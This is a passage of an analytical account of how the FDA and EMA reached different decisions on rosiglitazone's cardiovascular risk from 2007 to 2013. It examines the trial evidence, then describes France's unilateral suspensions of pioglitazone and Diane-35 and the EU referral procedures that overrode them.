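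In July 2007 an FDA analysis again linked the combination to heart failure and to ischaemia, a shortage of blood to the heart muscle, and the FDA advised doctors against it. At the end of the year the EMA removed its ban on the combination. The two labels ended up similar, but the FDA had become stricter and the EMA more lenient, which a general European preference for caution can't explain.

In 2007, the FDA and the EMA both decided to keep rosiglitazone on the market. The FDA's outside advisers voted 20–3 that the drug appeared to increase the risk of ischaemia and 22–1 that it should stay on sale, according to Healio (2010), a medical news publisher. The FDA's staff were more divided. The Office of Surveillance and Epidemiology, which monitors drugs after approval, wanted rosiglitazone removed, while the Office of New Drugs, which approves them, wanted a stronger label. Janet Woodcock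 chose the label. The EMA judged the data on ischaemia inconsistent, but in January 2008 its committee barred the drug for patients with acute coronary syndrome, meaning a heart attack or unstable angina (EMA, 2008).

Little had changed by early 2010. An expert advisory in the journal *Circulation* that February found too little data to prefer pioglitazone, the other glitazone, according to I.M. Matters (2010). In March the EMA's committee recommended renewing rosiglitazone's authorisation for five years. At about the same time, Woodcock told doctors that nothing learned since 2007 had changed the FDA's assessment, according to BioCentury's *Avandia rosiglitazone regulatory update* (2010). Within six months, the two agencies had reached different decisions.

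### What the studies found

In 2007 Steven Nissen and Kathy Wolski of the Cleveland Clinic raised the alarm after pooling the results of trials that GSK had been obliged to post on a website. Of 116 possible trials, 42 met their conditions, according to touchENDOCRINOLOGY's *The Blow Up*. Each had lasted more than 24 weeks, included a randomised control group and reported heart attacks and cardiovascular deaths. The trials covered about 28,000 patients, of whom about 0.6% had a heart attack (NEJM Clinician). The odds of a heart attack were 43% higher on rosiglitazone. Because heart attacks were so rare, that meant two or three extra per 1,000 patients over the six to twelve months that most trials lasted.

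Regulators had already seen a similar result in GSK's own analysis of 42 trials, which the EU added to the drug's product information in September 2006. In that analysis, 1.99% of patients on rosiglitazone had ischaemia, compared with 1.51% of the others.

The table gives the main results that both agencies had in 2010, most of them from the EMA's *Assessment report for AVAGLIM* (2010), which covers all three rosiglitazone products. A ratio above 1 means more events on the glitazone studied. The 95% confidence interval is in brackets, and if it includes 1, chance could account for the difference.

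| Study | Compared with | Heart attack | Other outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nissen and Wolski, 2007 (42 trials) | Placebo or other diabetes drugs | 1.43 (1.03–1.98) | Cardiovascular death: 1.64 (0.98–2.74) |
| Nissen and Wolski, 2010 (56 trials) | Placebo or other treatments | 1.28 (1.02–1.63) | Cardiovascular death: 1.03 (0.78–1.36) |
| FDA, 2010 (52 rosiglitazone trials) | Placebo or other diabetes drugs | 1.80 (1.03–3.25) | Cardiovascular death, heart attack or stroke: 1.44 (0.95–2.20) |
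| FDA, 2010 (29 pioglitazone trials) | Placebo or other diabetes drugs | 0.91 (0.53–1.53) | Cardiovascular death, heart attack or stroke: 0.83 (0.56–1.21) |
| RECORD (4,447 patients) | Metformin plus a sulphonylurea | 1.14 (0.80–1.63) | Cardiovascular death, heart attack or stroke: 0.93 (0.74–1.15) |
| Graham's Medicare cohort (227,571 patients) | Pioglitazone | 1.06 (0.96–1.18) | Heart attack, stroke, heart failure or death: 1.18 (1.12–1.23) |

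The EMA had demanded the RECORD trial in 2000. Patients already on metformin or a sulphonylurea either added rosiglitazone or took the two older drugs together, and were followed for an average of five and a half years. The aim was to show that rosiglitazone was not much worse than the older combination, defined in advance as an upper confidence limit below 1.20 on the ratio of hospitalisations or deaths from cardiovascular causes. About 320 patients in each group had one of these events, a ratio of 0.99 (0.85–1.16), which met the target. Heart failure was about twice as common with rosiglitazone, with a ratio of 2.10 (1.35–3.27).

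Critics focused on the trial's open-label design, in which doctors and patients knew who was taking which drug. A committee unaware of the treatments judged each event, but it saw only the cases the trial's doctors referred. If doctors referred fewer doubtful cases from patients on rosiglitazone, the committee could not have noticed. At the FDA's briefing, Deputy Commissioner Joshua Sharfstein said a new review should catch events that doctors had not properly referred (MDedge).

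Counting hospital admissions was another weakness. People with diabetes go to hospital for many cardiovascular reasons unrelated to the suspected harm. Those admissions occur about equally in both groups and pull the ratio towards 1. Because RECORD was designed to show the absence of a large difference, careless counting made success more likely, whereas it would make success less likely in a trial designed to find a difference. The EMA's committee recognised both weaknesses, even though it had requested RECORD.

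Two new studies appeared on 28 June 2010. One was Nissen and Wolski's update, which covered 35,531 patients and included RECORD. The other came from David Graham, the FDA epidemiologist who had estimated troglitazone's liver failures. Graham and his colleagues used the records of Medicare, the American public insurance programme for older people, to compare patients who had started rosiglitazone or pioglitazone between July 2006 and June 2009. The patients' average age was 74. After adjustment for recorded differences between the groups, those on rosiglitazone had more strokes, heart failure and deaths.

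FDA staff added their own analyses in July, using data on each patient rather than just each trial's published totals. They pooled the trials of each drug separately, and the results were mostly above 1 for rosiglitazone and mostly below 1 for pioglitazone.

### Why they could neither prove nor exclude harm

Most of these studies had too few events to reliably detect the suspected increase in risk. Kristina Dunder, who led the EMA's review, estimated the increase in cardiovascular events at 20% to 40% at the news conference on the suspension, according to The Hospitalist's *EMA Suspends Rosiglitazone; Defends Time Taken*. A trial that divides patients equally between two drugs needs about 42/(ln r)² events for a 90% chance of detecting a risk ratio of r, which is about 370 events for a 40% increase and more than 1,200 for a 20% increase. The FDA's 52 trials together had 109 cardiovascular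 deaths, heart attacks and strokes, and RECORD had 319.

RECORD did not contradict the pooled trials, though GSK and others often treated it as a rebuttal. Its confidence interval for the hazard ratio for heart attack ran from 0.80 to 1.63, so the result was compatible with anything from a 20% reduction in risk to a 63% increase. That range includes both of Nissen and Wolski's estimates.

Pooling the trials could not correct their flaws. Fifteen of the 56 trials in the 2010 update had no heart attacks. In most of the trials, no committee had checked the reports of heart attacks. In the FDA's analysis, 69% of the rosiglitazone patients were in trials lasting between two and six months. The EMA's committee pointed out that if the drug did harm by clogging arteries, the harm would probably not appear in that time.

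The FDA's comparison of the two glitazones was suggestive but indirect. Dividing rosiglitazone's ratio for the combined outcome by pioglitazone's gives about 1.7, with an interval of roughly 0.98 to 3.1, which just misses statistical significance even before accounting for differences between the two sets of trials. About 81% of the rosiglitazone patients were in placebo-controlled trials, compared with 39% of the pioglitazone patients, and the pioglitazone patients stayed on treatment 77 days longer on average.

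The Graham study recorded many events but did not assign patients to the drugs at random. Its records did not show who smoked or how long each patient had had diabetes. The study also covered the two years after Nissen and Wolski's first paper, when doctors who had read about the risk may have switched some kinds of patients to pioglitazone. A study of 36,628 younger patients who had started treatment before that publicity found no difference between the drugs, with a ratio of 1.03 (0.91–1.15). But its patients averaged 54 years old and had few heart attacks, so the EMA's committee found it only mildly reassuring.

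The two June studies found different harms. The pooled trials showed more heart attacks but no increase in cardiovascular deaths, while Medicare patients on rosiglitazone had more deaths but no clear excess of heart attacks. This may be because Graham compared rosiglitazone with pioglitazone, while the trials mostly compared it with other treatments. Still, the Medicare study was large enough that it should have shown an excess of heart attacks if the drug caused many. The EMA's committee treated the studies as reinforcing each other, which is fair only if the question is whether rosiglitazone damages the heart and circulation in some way.

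BARI 2D, a trial of patients who already had heart disease, pointed the other way. Almost 1,000 high-risk patients took rosiglitazone for nearly five years, and their ratio for heart attacks was 0.82 (0.58–1.14). But doctors could choose whether to prescribe the drug, so this comparison has the same basic weakness as Graham's.

A trial called TIDE might have settled the matter. GSK began it in May 2009, planning to enrol 16,000 patients and compare the two glitazones directly, with results expected in 2015 or 2016. By July 2010 it had 1,332 patients and was adding 84 a week. At that rate, enrolment alone would have taken more than three more years. The FDA stopped enrolment on 21 July.

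Pouwels and van Grootheest argued that the agencies were hardly more certain in 2010 than in 2007, but could no longer wait for more evidence. In 2007 both could put off a drastic decision until the results of the RECORD trial came out. By September 2010 those results were out but had not settled the question, and the TIDE trial had stalled. That change explains both agencies' decisions that autumn better than the new data do.

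### Europe finds no patients who need it

The EMA's committee consulted diabetes specialists on 19 July. They described the new knowledge as incremental but thought the balance of benefits and risks had moved further against rosiglitazone. They agreed that it had no unique benefit over pioglitazone and could not name a group of patients for whom it was the better choice. They had discussed younger patients without long-standing diabetes, but everyone with type 2 diabetes has a raised risk of heart disease. Testing each patient for heart disease before prescribing would be costly, and doctors would have to stop the drug whenever the disease developed later.

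The committee also wanted to know whether doctors were following the existing restrictions. EMA staff searched a database of more than 430 British general practices for people who had taken rosiglitazone between April 2008 and November 2009. About one in six had a heart problem that might have made the drug more dangerous. About 8% had a heart condition that ruled the drug out, and another 9% had ischaemic heart disease of a kind that called only for caution.

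This evidence had gaps. Nobody had checked the diagnoses, the database covered only one country, and its data ended before the publicity of 2010. GSK argued that European doctors were prescribing the drug appropriately and supplied figures showing that its use in patients with heart disease had fallen. The committee replied that prescriptions had already been falling before the 2008 restrictions, so the restrictions might not have caused the decline.

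GSK at first saw no need for new limits, but at a hearing in September it proposed restricting prescribing and allowing the drug's use only with metformin. The committee thought these limits unrealistic. Its advisers had already said that moving the drug to hospital specialists would go against the trend toward general practitioners providing diabetes care.

The committee did not need proof that rosiglitazone caused heart attacks to recommend suspending it. It called the increase in harm modest, but a modest increase can affect many people when heart disease is common. TIDE's planners assumed that about 2% of patients would have a heart attack, a stroke or a cardiovascular death each year. At that rate, a 20% to 40% increase would mean roughly 900 to 1,900 extra events a year among the 235,500 Americans who filled a rosiglitazone prescription in January 2010. The committee could find no group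 that gained enough to justify such a risk and no practical way to reduce it. The European Commission made the suspension binding on 3 December, according to the EMA.

Britain's advisory Commission on Human Medicines had also found no patients for whom the benefits still outweighed the risks, according to the British regulator's notice, *Rosiglitazone* (2010). About 109,000 people in the UK were taking the drug at the time (BBC).

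### The FDA keeps it for a few

The FDA's outside advisers met on 13 and 14 July. They voted 18–6 that rosiglitazone raised significant concern about ischaemia compared with diabetes drugs other than glitazones, and 21–3 that it did so compared with pioglitazone. But only seven of the 33 members saw a significant concern about deaths compared with pioglitazone.

Of the 32 FDA advisory panel members who voted, 12 wanted the drug off the market, 10 wanted stronger warnings and limits on its use, 7 wanted only a new label, and 3 wanted no change. Removal was the most popular option, but 20 members preferred to keep the drug available in some form.

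Two FDA offices also still disagreed, and The Pink Sheet's *Anatomy Of The Avandia Decision* (2010) described Woodcock as splitting the difference between their recommendations. In a 12-page memorandum, Woodcock wrote that the evidence of ischaemic risk was "not robust or consistent", but that there were several signals of concern and no reliable evidence to refute them. Cardiovascular Business' *Avandia stays in U.S. market with restrictions; EU seeks to shelve* listed the memorandum's reasons for not removing the drug: the size and even the existence of the risk were still uncertain, some patients could not control their blood sugar with other drugs and could not take pioglitazone, and some people already on rosiglitazone might want to stay on it once they understood the risk.

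Woodcock, Sharfstein and Hamburg (2010) defended the decision the same day in *Regulatory Action on Rosiglitazone*. They argued that a new label would not be enough, because doctors do not always read new warnings. They also argued against removing the drug, because it lowered blood sugar, and good control of blood sugar slows damage to the eyes and kidneys. Pioglitazone, the only other drug in the class, was under investigation for a possible link to bladder cancer, so a patient with a history of that disease might reasonably refuse it. With much still uncertain, the FDA saw some value in keeping both drugs.

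The FDA set different rules for new and existing patients. New patients could take rosiglitazone only if other drugs had failed and they had decided against pioglitazone for medical reasons. Existing users who seemed to be benefiting could stay on it. The argument about patients with no alternative does not apply to this larger group, many of whom could have switched drugs. The FDA was letting them decide for themselves whether to accept an uncertain risk.

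Under the REMS, retail pharmacies could keep selling the drug until 18 November 2011, almost 14 months after the announcement, according to the FDA's *Updated Risk Evaluation and Mitigation Strategy (REMS) to Restrict Access* (2011). After that, enrolled patients could get it only by mail from certified pharmacies. The number of users had already halved to about 119,000 by October 2010, well before these limits took effect. The programme eventually covered only a few thousand people.

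The FDA also ended the TIDE trial, because the trial's doctors would have had to tell volunteers that rosiglitazone might be worse for the heart than pioglitazone and that they would be unlikely to receive rosiglitazone outside the trial. Instead, the FDA ordered GSK to have independent researchers re-examine the RECORD trial patient by patient.

Sidney Wolfe of Public Citizen, who had petitioned against troglitazone, thought the FDA should have banned rosiglitazone as Europe had. In *FDA's Decision Not to Take Diabetes Drug Avandia Off the Market*, he accused the agency of giving in to industry pressure. George Bakris, a University of Chicago professor who had received speaking fees from GSK, called the European suspension "too draconian", according to Healio's *FDA restricts rosiglitazone use* (2010).

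### Did the agencies differ only in their tools?

Margaret Hamburg, the FDA's commissioner, told reporters that the two agencies had "evaluated the same evidence and reached similar conclusions", and that their approaches differed partly because they had different tools. Hans-Georg Eichler, the EMA's senior medical officer, gave much the same explanation, saying that Europe had already heavily restricted rosiglitazone but doctors were still prescribing it to the wrong patients.

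This is partly true. Europe's restrictions were mostly instructions to doctors, and the British records suggested that doctors sometimes ignored them. A REMS could stop a pharmacy from supplying the drug to anyone who had not enrolled. If the EMA had been able to set up an EU-wide programme like this, it might have taken GSK's proposals more seriously.

Pouwels and van Grootheest replied that the FDA's choice implied that rosiglitazone's benefits exceeded its risks for the patients who could get it under the restricted-access program (REMS), whereas the EMA had concluded that no such group could be identified. On this view, the agencies disagreed about the drug's medical value as well as how to regulate it.

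A defender of the agencies could answer that the REMS itself created the group. The EMA had judged the drug under "the normal conditions of use", in which busy general practitioners prescribe it to all sorts of patients. A drug might do more harm than good under those conditions but not when strict controls limit it to people with no other option. Both agencies could then be right about their own markets.

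The EMA objected that doctors would choose the wrong patients for rosiglitazone, and its specialists could not say who the right ones were. They thought the drug's effects, apart from those on the heart, were so similar to pioglitazone's that no group would do better on rosiglitazone. The FDA named such a group, people whom nothing else had helped and who could not take pioglitazone, but it had no trial in those patients. Woodcock and colleagues conceded that nobody had defined in advance a population known to do better on rosiglitazone. They relied on its known effect on blood sugar and left the remaining judgment to doctors and patients.

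The agencies also described the risk differently. The EMA's committee called both Nissen and Wolski's update and Graham's study "robust", a word Woodcock did not use for the evidence as a whole. The committee concluded that rosiglitazone increased patients' risk of cardiovascular harm, while the FDA considered the question still open. Hamburg's phrase "similar conclusions" applies only to the agencies' shared view that there was enough reason for concern to act.

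The best test of the explanation is the disagreement within the FDA. The surveillance office and the new-drugs office worked under the same law with the same data and gave opposite advice, in 2007 and again in 2010. If the surveillance office had made the final decision, the United States would have removed the drug too. The FDA could legally have opened withdrawal proceedings or asked GSK to give up the approval, as it had asked Warner-Lambert to do in 2000. Woodcock's reported reasons for keeping rosiglitazone did not include a lack of power to remove it.

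European and American officials also disagreed about how much weight to give a drug's effect on blood sugar. On 18 October 2010 Alasdair Breckenridge, chairman of the MHRA, told a conference in Washington that there was "very little difference indeed" between the two decisions. According to *HbA1c Smackdown* (Sutter, 2010), Breckenridge then said that regulators would no longer approve rosiglitazone on the strength of HbA1c, a blood test that reflects average blood sugar over recent months. Woodcock, in the audience, objected that HbA1c was a very good measure of whether a diabetes drug worked, and recalled untreated patients arriving at hospital in a coma. Woodcock said the question about rosiglitazone was its safety.

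Breckenridge was not speaking for the EMA, whose committee did credit rosiglitazone with controlling blood sugar. In one trial the drug's effect lasted longer than that of metformin or a sulphonylurea. But the committee noted little direct evidence that the drug reduced eye, foot or kidney complications, and it found no "clear clinical benefits" to balance the risk to the heart. Woodcock and colleagues treated better blood sugar control as a reliable sign that those complications would develop more slowly.

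The agencies had different regulatory tools, which explains why Europe did not copy the American programme but not why the FDA wanted to keep the drug on the market. They also placed the burden of proof differently. The EMA required GSK to show that some patients clearly benefited from rosiglitazone, whereas the FDA was willing to leave it available to a few patients while the danger remained unproven.

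In practice, the European suspension and the US restrictions had nearly the same result until 2013. Nissen, who wanted the drug withdrawn, had predicted this because so few Americans would qualify for it.

### After 2010

Researchers at the Duke Clinical Research Institute re-examined RECORD's patient records. They put the ratio for cardiovascular death, heart attack or stroke at 0.95 (0.78–1.17), close to the original 0.93, according to Managed Healthcare Executive. Any events RECORD's doctors had kept from the committee were too few to change the result.

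In 2013, most of the FDA's advisers agreed that the two analyses were consistent. Thomas Marciniak, an FDA reviewer who had long criticised RECORD, told them that its design and conduct were too poor "to provide any reassurance" about rosiglitazone (Healio, 2013). In November the FDA lifted its restrictions on prescribing and dispensing. Nissen (2013), in *Rosiglitazone*, called the affair "a case of regulatory hubris".

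The re-examination could correct only some of RECORD's faults. It could find events that doctors had recorded but not reported, and reclassify events that the committee had misjudged. It could not change the fact that doctors and patients knew which drug they were using, or that the trial was too small and had produced too few events. It also could not show how rosiglitazone compared with pioglitazone, because no RECORD patient had been assigned to take pioglitazone.

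How reassuring the result looks also depends on which events are counted. In the original analysis, patients on rosiglitazone had somewhat more heart attacks (hazard ratio 1.14) and fewer strokes (0.72). Chance could explain either difference, but in a combined count the fewer strokes offset the extra heart attacks. RECORD makes a 40% increase in the combined outcome over the older drugs very unlikely, if its doctors recorded events fairly, but the original analysis could not rule out an increase that large in heart attacks alone.

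Whether rosiglitazone meets the FDA's own standard for diabetes drugs depends on which evidence is used. In guidance from 2008, the agency proposed that the upper limit of the confidence interval for cardiovascular risk should be below 1.8 before approval and below 1.3 afterwards. Rosiglitazone's upper limit was 2.20 in the FDA's pooled analysis of 52 trials, which is above both thresholds, but 1.17 in the re-examined RECORD trial, which is below both. By lifting the restrictions, the FDA in effect preferred one long trial with a weak design to many short ones designed for another purpose. That was a reasonable judgement about which evidence to trust, but Marciniak and Nissen had serious grounds for the opposite judgement.

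Rosiglitazone never returned to the European market. According to the EMA's *Avandia*, its authorisation expired on 11 July 2015, while still suspended, because the company did not apply to renew it. The Duke analysis would probably not have met the EMA's condition for lifting the suspension, because a trial in which rosiglitazone did about as well as metformin and a sulphonylurea counters the claim that it was dangerous but does not show that any patients need it.

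The later evidence supports the FDA's position on heart attacks. Woodcock was right that the risk was unproven, and the EMA's committee was too confident in calling the studies of June 2010 robust. The evidence does less to weaken the case for suspension, because rosiglitazone doubled the risk of heart failure in RECORD, women taking it broke more bones, and most patients had a close substitute. The suspension spared many people if the drug did cause heart attacks, and if it did not, Europeans lost little, except for the few who could not take pioglitazone.

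The FDA's 2010 restriction was defensible for similar reasons, since it kept the drug available to those few patients while exposing hardly anyone else. Both agencies took a greater risk in 2007, when they left rosiglitazone in wide use for three more years. They relied mainly on warnings that many doctors could overlook while they waited for a trial whose open-label design was already fixed.

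## Pioglitazone and Diane-35: when one EU country stops a drug and the others do not

After the EU suspended rosiglitazone in 2010, pioglitazone was the only glitazone left on its market. In June 2011 France stopped the use of pioglitazone because of a link to bladder cancer, but six weeks later the EMA recommended keeping it. In 2013 France and the EMA also disagreed over Diane-35, an acne pill that can cause blood clots.

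French experts sat on the European committees that rejected their view, so both sides had the same evidence when those committees voted. EU law lets one country stop a drug quickly but then imposes a common decision on all member countries, so they can't go on disagreeing as Britain and the United States did over troglitazone.

### How a national halt leads to an EU decision

The European Commission grants some medicines, including pioglitazone, a single authorisation valid in every member state, while national agencies authorise others, including Diane-35, country by country. Article 107i of *Directive 2001/83/EC* (2001), as amended, allows a country that sees an urgent danger to public health to suspend a medicine's authorisation and prohibit its use on its own territory. The country must give its reasons to the Commission, the EMA and the other member states by the next working day. The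 suspension and prohibition can last only until the EU makes a definitive decision.

A member state must start an urgent joint review as soon as it considers suspending or revoking a medicine's authorisation for safety reasons, or when a company reports that it has stopped selling a medicine for such reasons. Companies can't start the review or opt out of it. If only one member state has authorised the medicine, that state handles the problem alone.

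The EMA announces the review and asks companies, doctors and the public for evidence, giving them up to 20 days. Its safety committee, the Pharmacovigilance Risk Assessment Committee, then has 60 days to make a recommendation. According to the EMA's *Questions and answers*, the members leading the review circulate their assessment by day 20, other members comment by day 35, and the committee decides by day 60, or sooner if the case is urgent.

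The next step depends on who authorised the medicine. If the review covers any medicine with an EU-wide authorisation, the Committee for Medicinal Products for Human Use has 30 days to adopt an opinion, and the Commission then makes the decision. If national agencies authorised all the medicines, the recommendation goes to a coordination group of those agencies, the CMDh, which also has 30 days. The member states carry out whatever the group agrees unanimously; otherwise, the majority's position goes to the Commission for a binding decision. Every member state must follow the result, including the one that stopped the drug, but the committees have to publish the dissenters' reasons.

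The urgent procedure is one of several kinds of referral. The table gives the main ones, based on EMA's *Referral procedures*.

| Referral | When it applies |
|---|---|
| Article 107i | A safety problem may need urgent action, such as a suspension |
| Article 20 | The problem concerns only medicines with an EU-wide authorisation |
| Article 31 | A concern about safety, quality or effectiveness affects the interests of the whole EU |
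| Article 30 | Countries have made different decisions about a medicine over the years, for example about who may take it |
| Article 29(4) | Countries disagree about authorising a medicine because it might pose a serious risk to public health |
| Article 13 | Countries disagree, for the same reason, about changing an existing authorisation |

The urgent procedure has existed in this form since July 2012, when it replaced one that began only after a country had changed, suspended or revoked an authorisation. The EU has just reformed its medicines law again, but most of the new provisions will apply only from December 2028, according to EPTRI's *New EU Pharmaceutical Legislation adopted* (2026).

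### Pioglitazone: agreement on the risk, disagreement on the need

The EMA was already reviewing pioglitazone when France acted. The Commission had requested the review in March 2011 under Article 20. *Point sur les Arbitrages Européens* (Lechat, 2011), a presentation by the French agency's head of drug evaluation, traced the alarm to interim results from a study of Kaiser Permanente patients in northern California. The French agency, called Afssaps until 2012 and the ANSM since, had also begun to receive more reports of bladder cancer in people taking the drug.

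In April the drug safety committee at Afssaps proposed suspending pioglitazone. The agency's licensing committee preferred to wait for the European review and a study by the national health insurer, according to *Données disponibles au 31 mai 2010 sur la sécurité de la PIOGLITAZONE*. In the meantime, the agency warned doctors about the possible risk.

The insurer's researchers began work on 11 April and were able to finish in less than two months because they already had insurance and hospital records for 49.7 million people. CNAMTS's *Étude observationnelle du risque de cancer de la vessie* (2011) selected patients who were taking diabetes drugs in 2006 and followed them until 2009. Of these, 155,535 had taken pioglitazone. Their rate of bladder cancer was 22% higher than that of the other diabetic patients (hazard ratio 1.22, 1.05–1.43), and the risk rose with the length of treatment.

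Insurance records rarely show who smokes, and smoking is a major cause of bladder cancer. Uneven smoking rates could explain a difference as small as 22%, although the rise in risk with longer treatment makes that explanation somewhat less likely.

The licensing committee saw the results on 9 June and judged that pioglitazone's risks now outweighed its benefits. The same day, the agency decided to suspend the drug from 11 July, which gave patients a month to see a doctor and change treatment. About 230,000 people in France were taking it, according to Afssaps' *Suspension de l’utilisation des médicaments contenant de la pioglitazone (Actos®, Competact®)* (2011).

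Germany took a milder step. Takeda (2011), the drug's maker, informed German doctors on 10 June that the country's regulator, BfArM, advised them not to start new patients on pioglitazone and told existing patients not to stop without consulting their doctor. The FDA also kept the drug on sale. In a notice reproduced in *Drug Information Update* (2011), it warned that taking pioglitazone for more than a year might increase the risk of bladder cancer. It based the warning on a planned five-year analysis of a ten-year study.

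On 21 July the EMA's committee recommended keeping pioglitazone with new restrictions, though it accepted that the drug slightly increased the risk of bladder cancer. EMA's *European Medicines Agency recommends new contra-indications and warnings for pioglitazone* gives relative risks between 1.12 and 1.33 for the French cohort, the American Kaiser cohort and a British study. The American cohort therefore didn't contradict the French one, and regulators did not split because they chose between rival studies.

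The committee also had pooled data from randomised trials, in which 19 of 12,506 patients on pioglitazone developed bladder cancer, compared with 7 of 10,212 patients not taking it. Treated as one large trial, these figures give a risk ratio of about 2.2, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.9 to 5.3. The difference could be due to chance, but the figures are also compatible with a risk much larger than the French estimate.

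Even if pioglitazone did cause cancer, it harmed few patients. If French patients had the same background risk as the comparison patients in the trials, a 22% increase would mean about 35 extra cancers among 230,000 users over a period as long as the trials. Whether that was acceptable depended on how many of those users needed the drug.

The EMA's committee and its outside diabetes specialists believed that pioglitazone was useful for some patients whom other treatments could not adequately help. The committee thought the drug's benefits exceeded its risks in patients who responded to it. It barred the drug for anyone who had or had ever had bladder cancer, or who had visible blood in the urine that doctors had not yet investigated. It also told doctors to check after three to six months whether the treatment was working.

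The committee was now trusting doctors more than it had ten months earlier, when it doubted that they would select the right patients for rosiglitazone. The two positions are compatible, because patients who lost rosiglitazone could usually switch to pioglitazone, whereas suspending pioglitazone would have left Europe without any glitazone. The French agency reached the opposite conclusion from much the same estimate of the risk, so a better estimate would probably not have ended the disagreement.

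### France resists

France, Germany and Romania voted against the EMA committee's opinion, according to Lechat. The French agency kept pioglitazone suspended, and the health minister, Xavier Bertrand, told *Le Figaro* that there would be a standoff if the Commission forced France to put the drug back on sale (reported in *Le Quotidien du Pharmacien*, "Pioglitazone la France prête au bras de fer avec l’Europe").

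The Commission proposed a decision at the end of August. On 8 September France asked for a meeting of the Standing Committee, where member states examine the Commission's draft decisions. The Commission also asked the EMA's committee to clarify its opinion, and in October that committee confirmed that pioglitazone should stay on the market, but made it clearer that doctors should use it only when drugs such as metformin had failed or were unsuitable. French pressure may have contributed to that wording.

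In its October reply to *Question écrite n° 111602*, a written question from a member of the Assemblée nationale, the French government said its representatives would keep trying to persuade the other countries and the Commission to remove the drug throughout the EU.

France did not win that argument, but pioglitazone did not go back on sale there either. EU governments decide for themselves which medicines their public insurance will pay for, and France stopped paying for this one on 1 December 2011. ANSM noted in *De nouvelles études confirment l’augmentation du risque de cancer de la vessie* (2012) that the drug was still not on sale in France that June. An EU authorisation allows a company to sell a drug, but Takeda would have had little reason to return to a market where patients had to pay the full price.

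After the EMA's opinion, Germany's BfArM also continued to advise against starting new patients on the drug, according to its *Dear Doctor Letter (Rote-Hand-Brief) on medicinal products containing pioglitazone (Actos®, Competact®, Tandemact®)*. The French agency later wrote that Germany had taken the same decision as France, which was an exaggeration, because German patients already on the drug could stay on it. A year after the French halt, the EMA's committee still supported limited use, Germany still advised against new use, and French pharmacies still did not sell the drug.

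By then researchers had published or presented several more studies. The table compares the main ones with the French cohort, using the figures the French agency gave in 2012.

| Data | Patients | Bladder cancer ratio |
|---|---|---|
| French health insurance | 155,535 on pioglitazone | 1.22 (1.05–1.43) |
| British general practice records, case-control analysis | 115,727 starting diabetes pills | 1.83 (1.10–3.05) |
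| The same British database, cohort analysis | 207,714, including 23,548 on pioglitazone | 1.16 (0.83–1.62) |
| Takeda's comparison with insulin | 56,536, including 38,588 on pioglitazone | 0.92 (0.63–1.33) |

The French agency saw the new studies as supporting its decision, although only some of them found a statistically significant increase. The studies disagree less than they appear to, because all four confidence intervals include the French estimate of 1.22 and the two British results came from the same database. Takeda's study, the only one with a ratio below 1, followed patients for about two years, which may be too short for a drug-induced cancer to appear.

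Another British study found that people who had taken a glitazone for five years had about 2.5 times the bladder cancer risk of those on a sulphonylurea (1.12–5.77). It found no significant difference in risk between pioglitazone and rosiglitazone, so its researchers suggested that both drugs might cause the disease. If both do, the possible link to bladder cancer was a poor reason for the FDA to keep rosiglitazone as an alternative to pioglitazone.

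### Diane-35: a known risk and a widespread misuse

Diane-35 contains two hormones, cyproterone acetate and ethinylestradiol. Bayer sold it as an acne treatment, but it also prevents pregnancy. Many women in France took it only as a contraceptive, which its authorisation did not cover.

Around the beginning of February 2013, the French agency announced that it would suspend Diane-35 and its generic copies within three months. PMLive's *France suspends Diane 35 despite EMA recommendation* reported that the agency was concerned about several deaths linked to blood clots. Its reasons, listed in BioCentury's *Diane 35 cyproterone/ethinylestradiol regulatory update* (2013), were that the drug raised the risk of clots in the veins, as doctors had known for many years, that it worked only moderately well against acne, and that patients had alternatives.

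The announcement started an urgent review under the new Article 107i procedure. In mid-May the EMA's safety committee concluded that the benefits of Diane-35 outweighed its risks for a specific group of patients, provided that regulators added new contraindications and warnings (EMA's *Meeting highlights from the Pharmacovigilance Risk Assessment Committee (PRAC) 13-16 May 2013* (2013)). France still went ahead with its suspension, which took effect on 21 May.

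The French position was more consistent with the committee's than it seemed, because the committee had approved of Diane-35 only under conditions that were not yet in force. ANSM's *Diane 35 et ses génériques* (2013) described the recommendation as favourable only for restricted uses and subject to major changes, and said the agency was carrying out the suspension while it waited for the Commission. According to Le Quotidien du Médecin's *Retrait officiel de Diane 35*, the agency also called the recommendation only a first step and acknowledged that the final decision would apply in France.

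Business Standard's *Acne pill benefits outweigh blood clot risk* reported that the coordination group endorsed the safety committee's recommendation about two weeks later, by 26 votes to one. France cast the only vote against, which could not change the outcome but meant the matter had to go to the Commission instead of straight back to the national agencies. Member states would have 30 days to comply with the Commission's decision.

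The group limited Diane-35 to women of reproductive age with excess hair growth or with moderate or severe acne caused by sensitivity to male hormones. Doctors were to try creams or antibiotic pills first, according to Le Quotidien du Pharmacien's *Bénéfice confirmé* (2013). Women were not to take it with a hormonal contraceptive, since it already acts as one.

The Commission decided later that year to maintain the authorisation, according to an updated statement (EMA, 2013). That decision overrode the French suspension, and sales in France resumed. Pioglitazone's return had depended partly on public insurance, but France's suspended authorisation for Diane-35 came back into force because the other countries wanted to keep the drug.

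France lost the vote but obtained stricter rules for Diane-35 throughout the EU. It is less clear whether those rules resolved its complaint. French doctors had been prescribing the drug outside its authorised use, and the EU mainly changed the wording of that authorisation. Clearer warnings might influence some doctors who had not thought much about the risk of clots, but they would do less to change the habits of doctors who knowingly prescribed an acne drug as a contraceptive.

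### What the common decision gained and cost

The EU reached a common position on both drugs much sooner than Britain and the United States did on troglitazone. The EMA gave its opinion on pioglitazone 42 days after the French announcement, though its review had begun in March. The vote on Diane-35 came about four months after France announced its plans. Other countries also had to examine the French evidence and defend their own decisions, which they could otherwise have avoided doing.

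One French halt took effect after a month and the other after more than three. There were good reasons for delay, since patients who suddenly stop a diabetes drug can lose control of their blood sugar, and women who stop Diane-35 need another contraceptive. But giving three months' notice for a risk known for years is an odd use of a power meant for urgent dangers. France seems to have used the threat of a halt partly to get a European review on its own terms.

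Lechat's presentation credited France with eight reviews, including the one on pioglitazone. The background was a scandal over benfluorex (Mediator), a drug that had damaged patients' heart valves while French officials left it on sale. Prescrire, an independent French drug bulletin, welcomed the suspension of pioglitazone as a sign that the French agency was learning from that failure. The scandal may explain why French officials preferred to act early, but it does not show whether they were right about the drugs.

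French critics objected most to the loss of national control. Le Quotidien du Médecin's *Les agences sanitaires frappées de frilosité* pointed out that the French agency could not impose its view on a drug with an EU authorisation, even though it had been more cautious than the EMA. The objection is stronger for Diane-35 than for pioglitazone. If doctors in one country misuse a drug far more than doctors elsewhere, its risks may outweigh its benefits only in that country. In that case, any single EU-wide decision would be wrong for at least one country.

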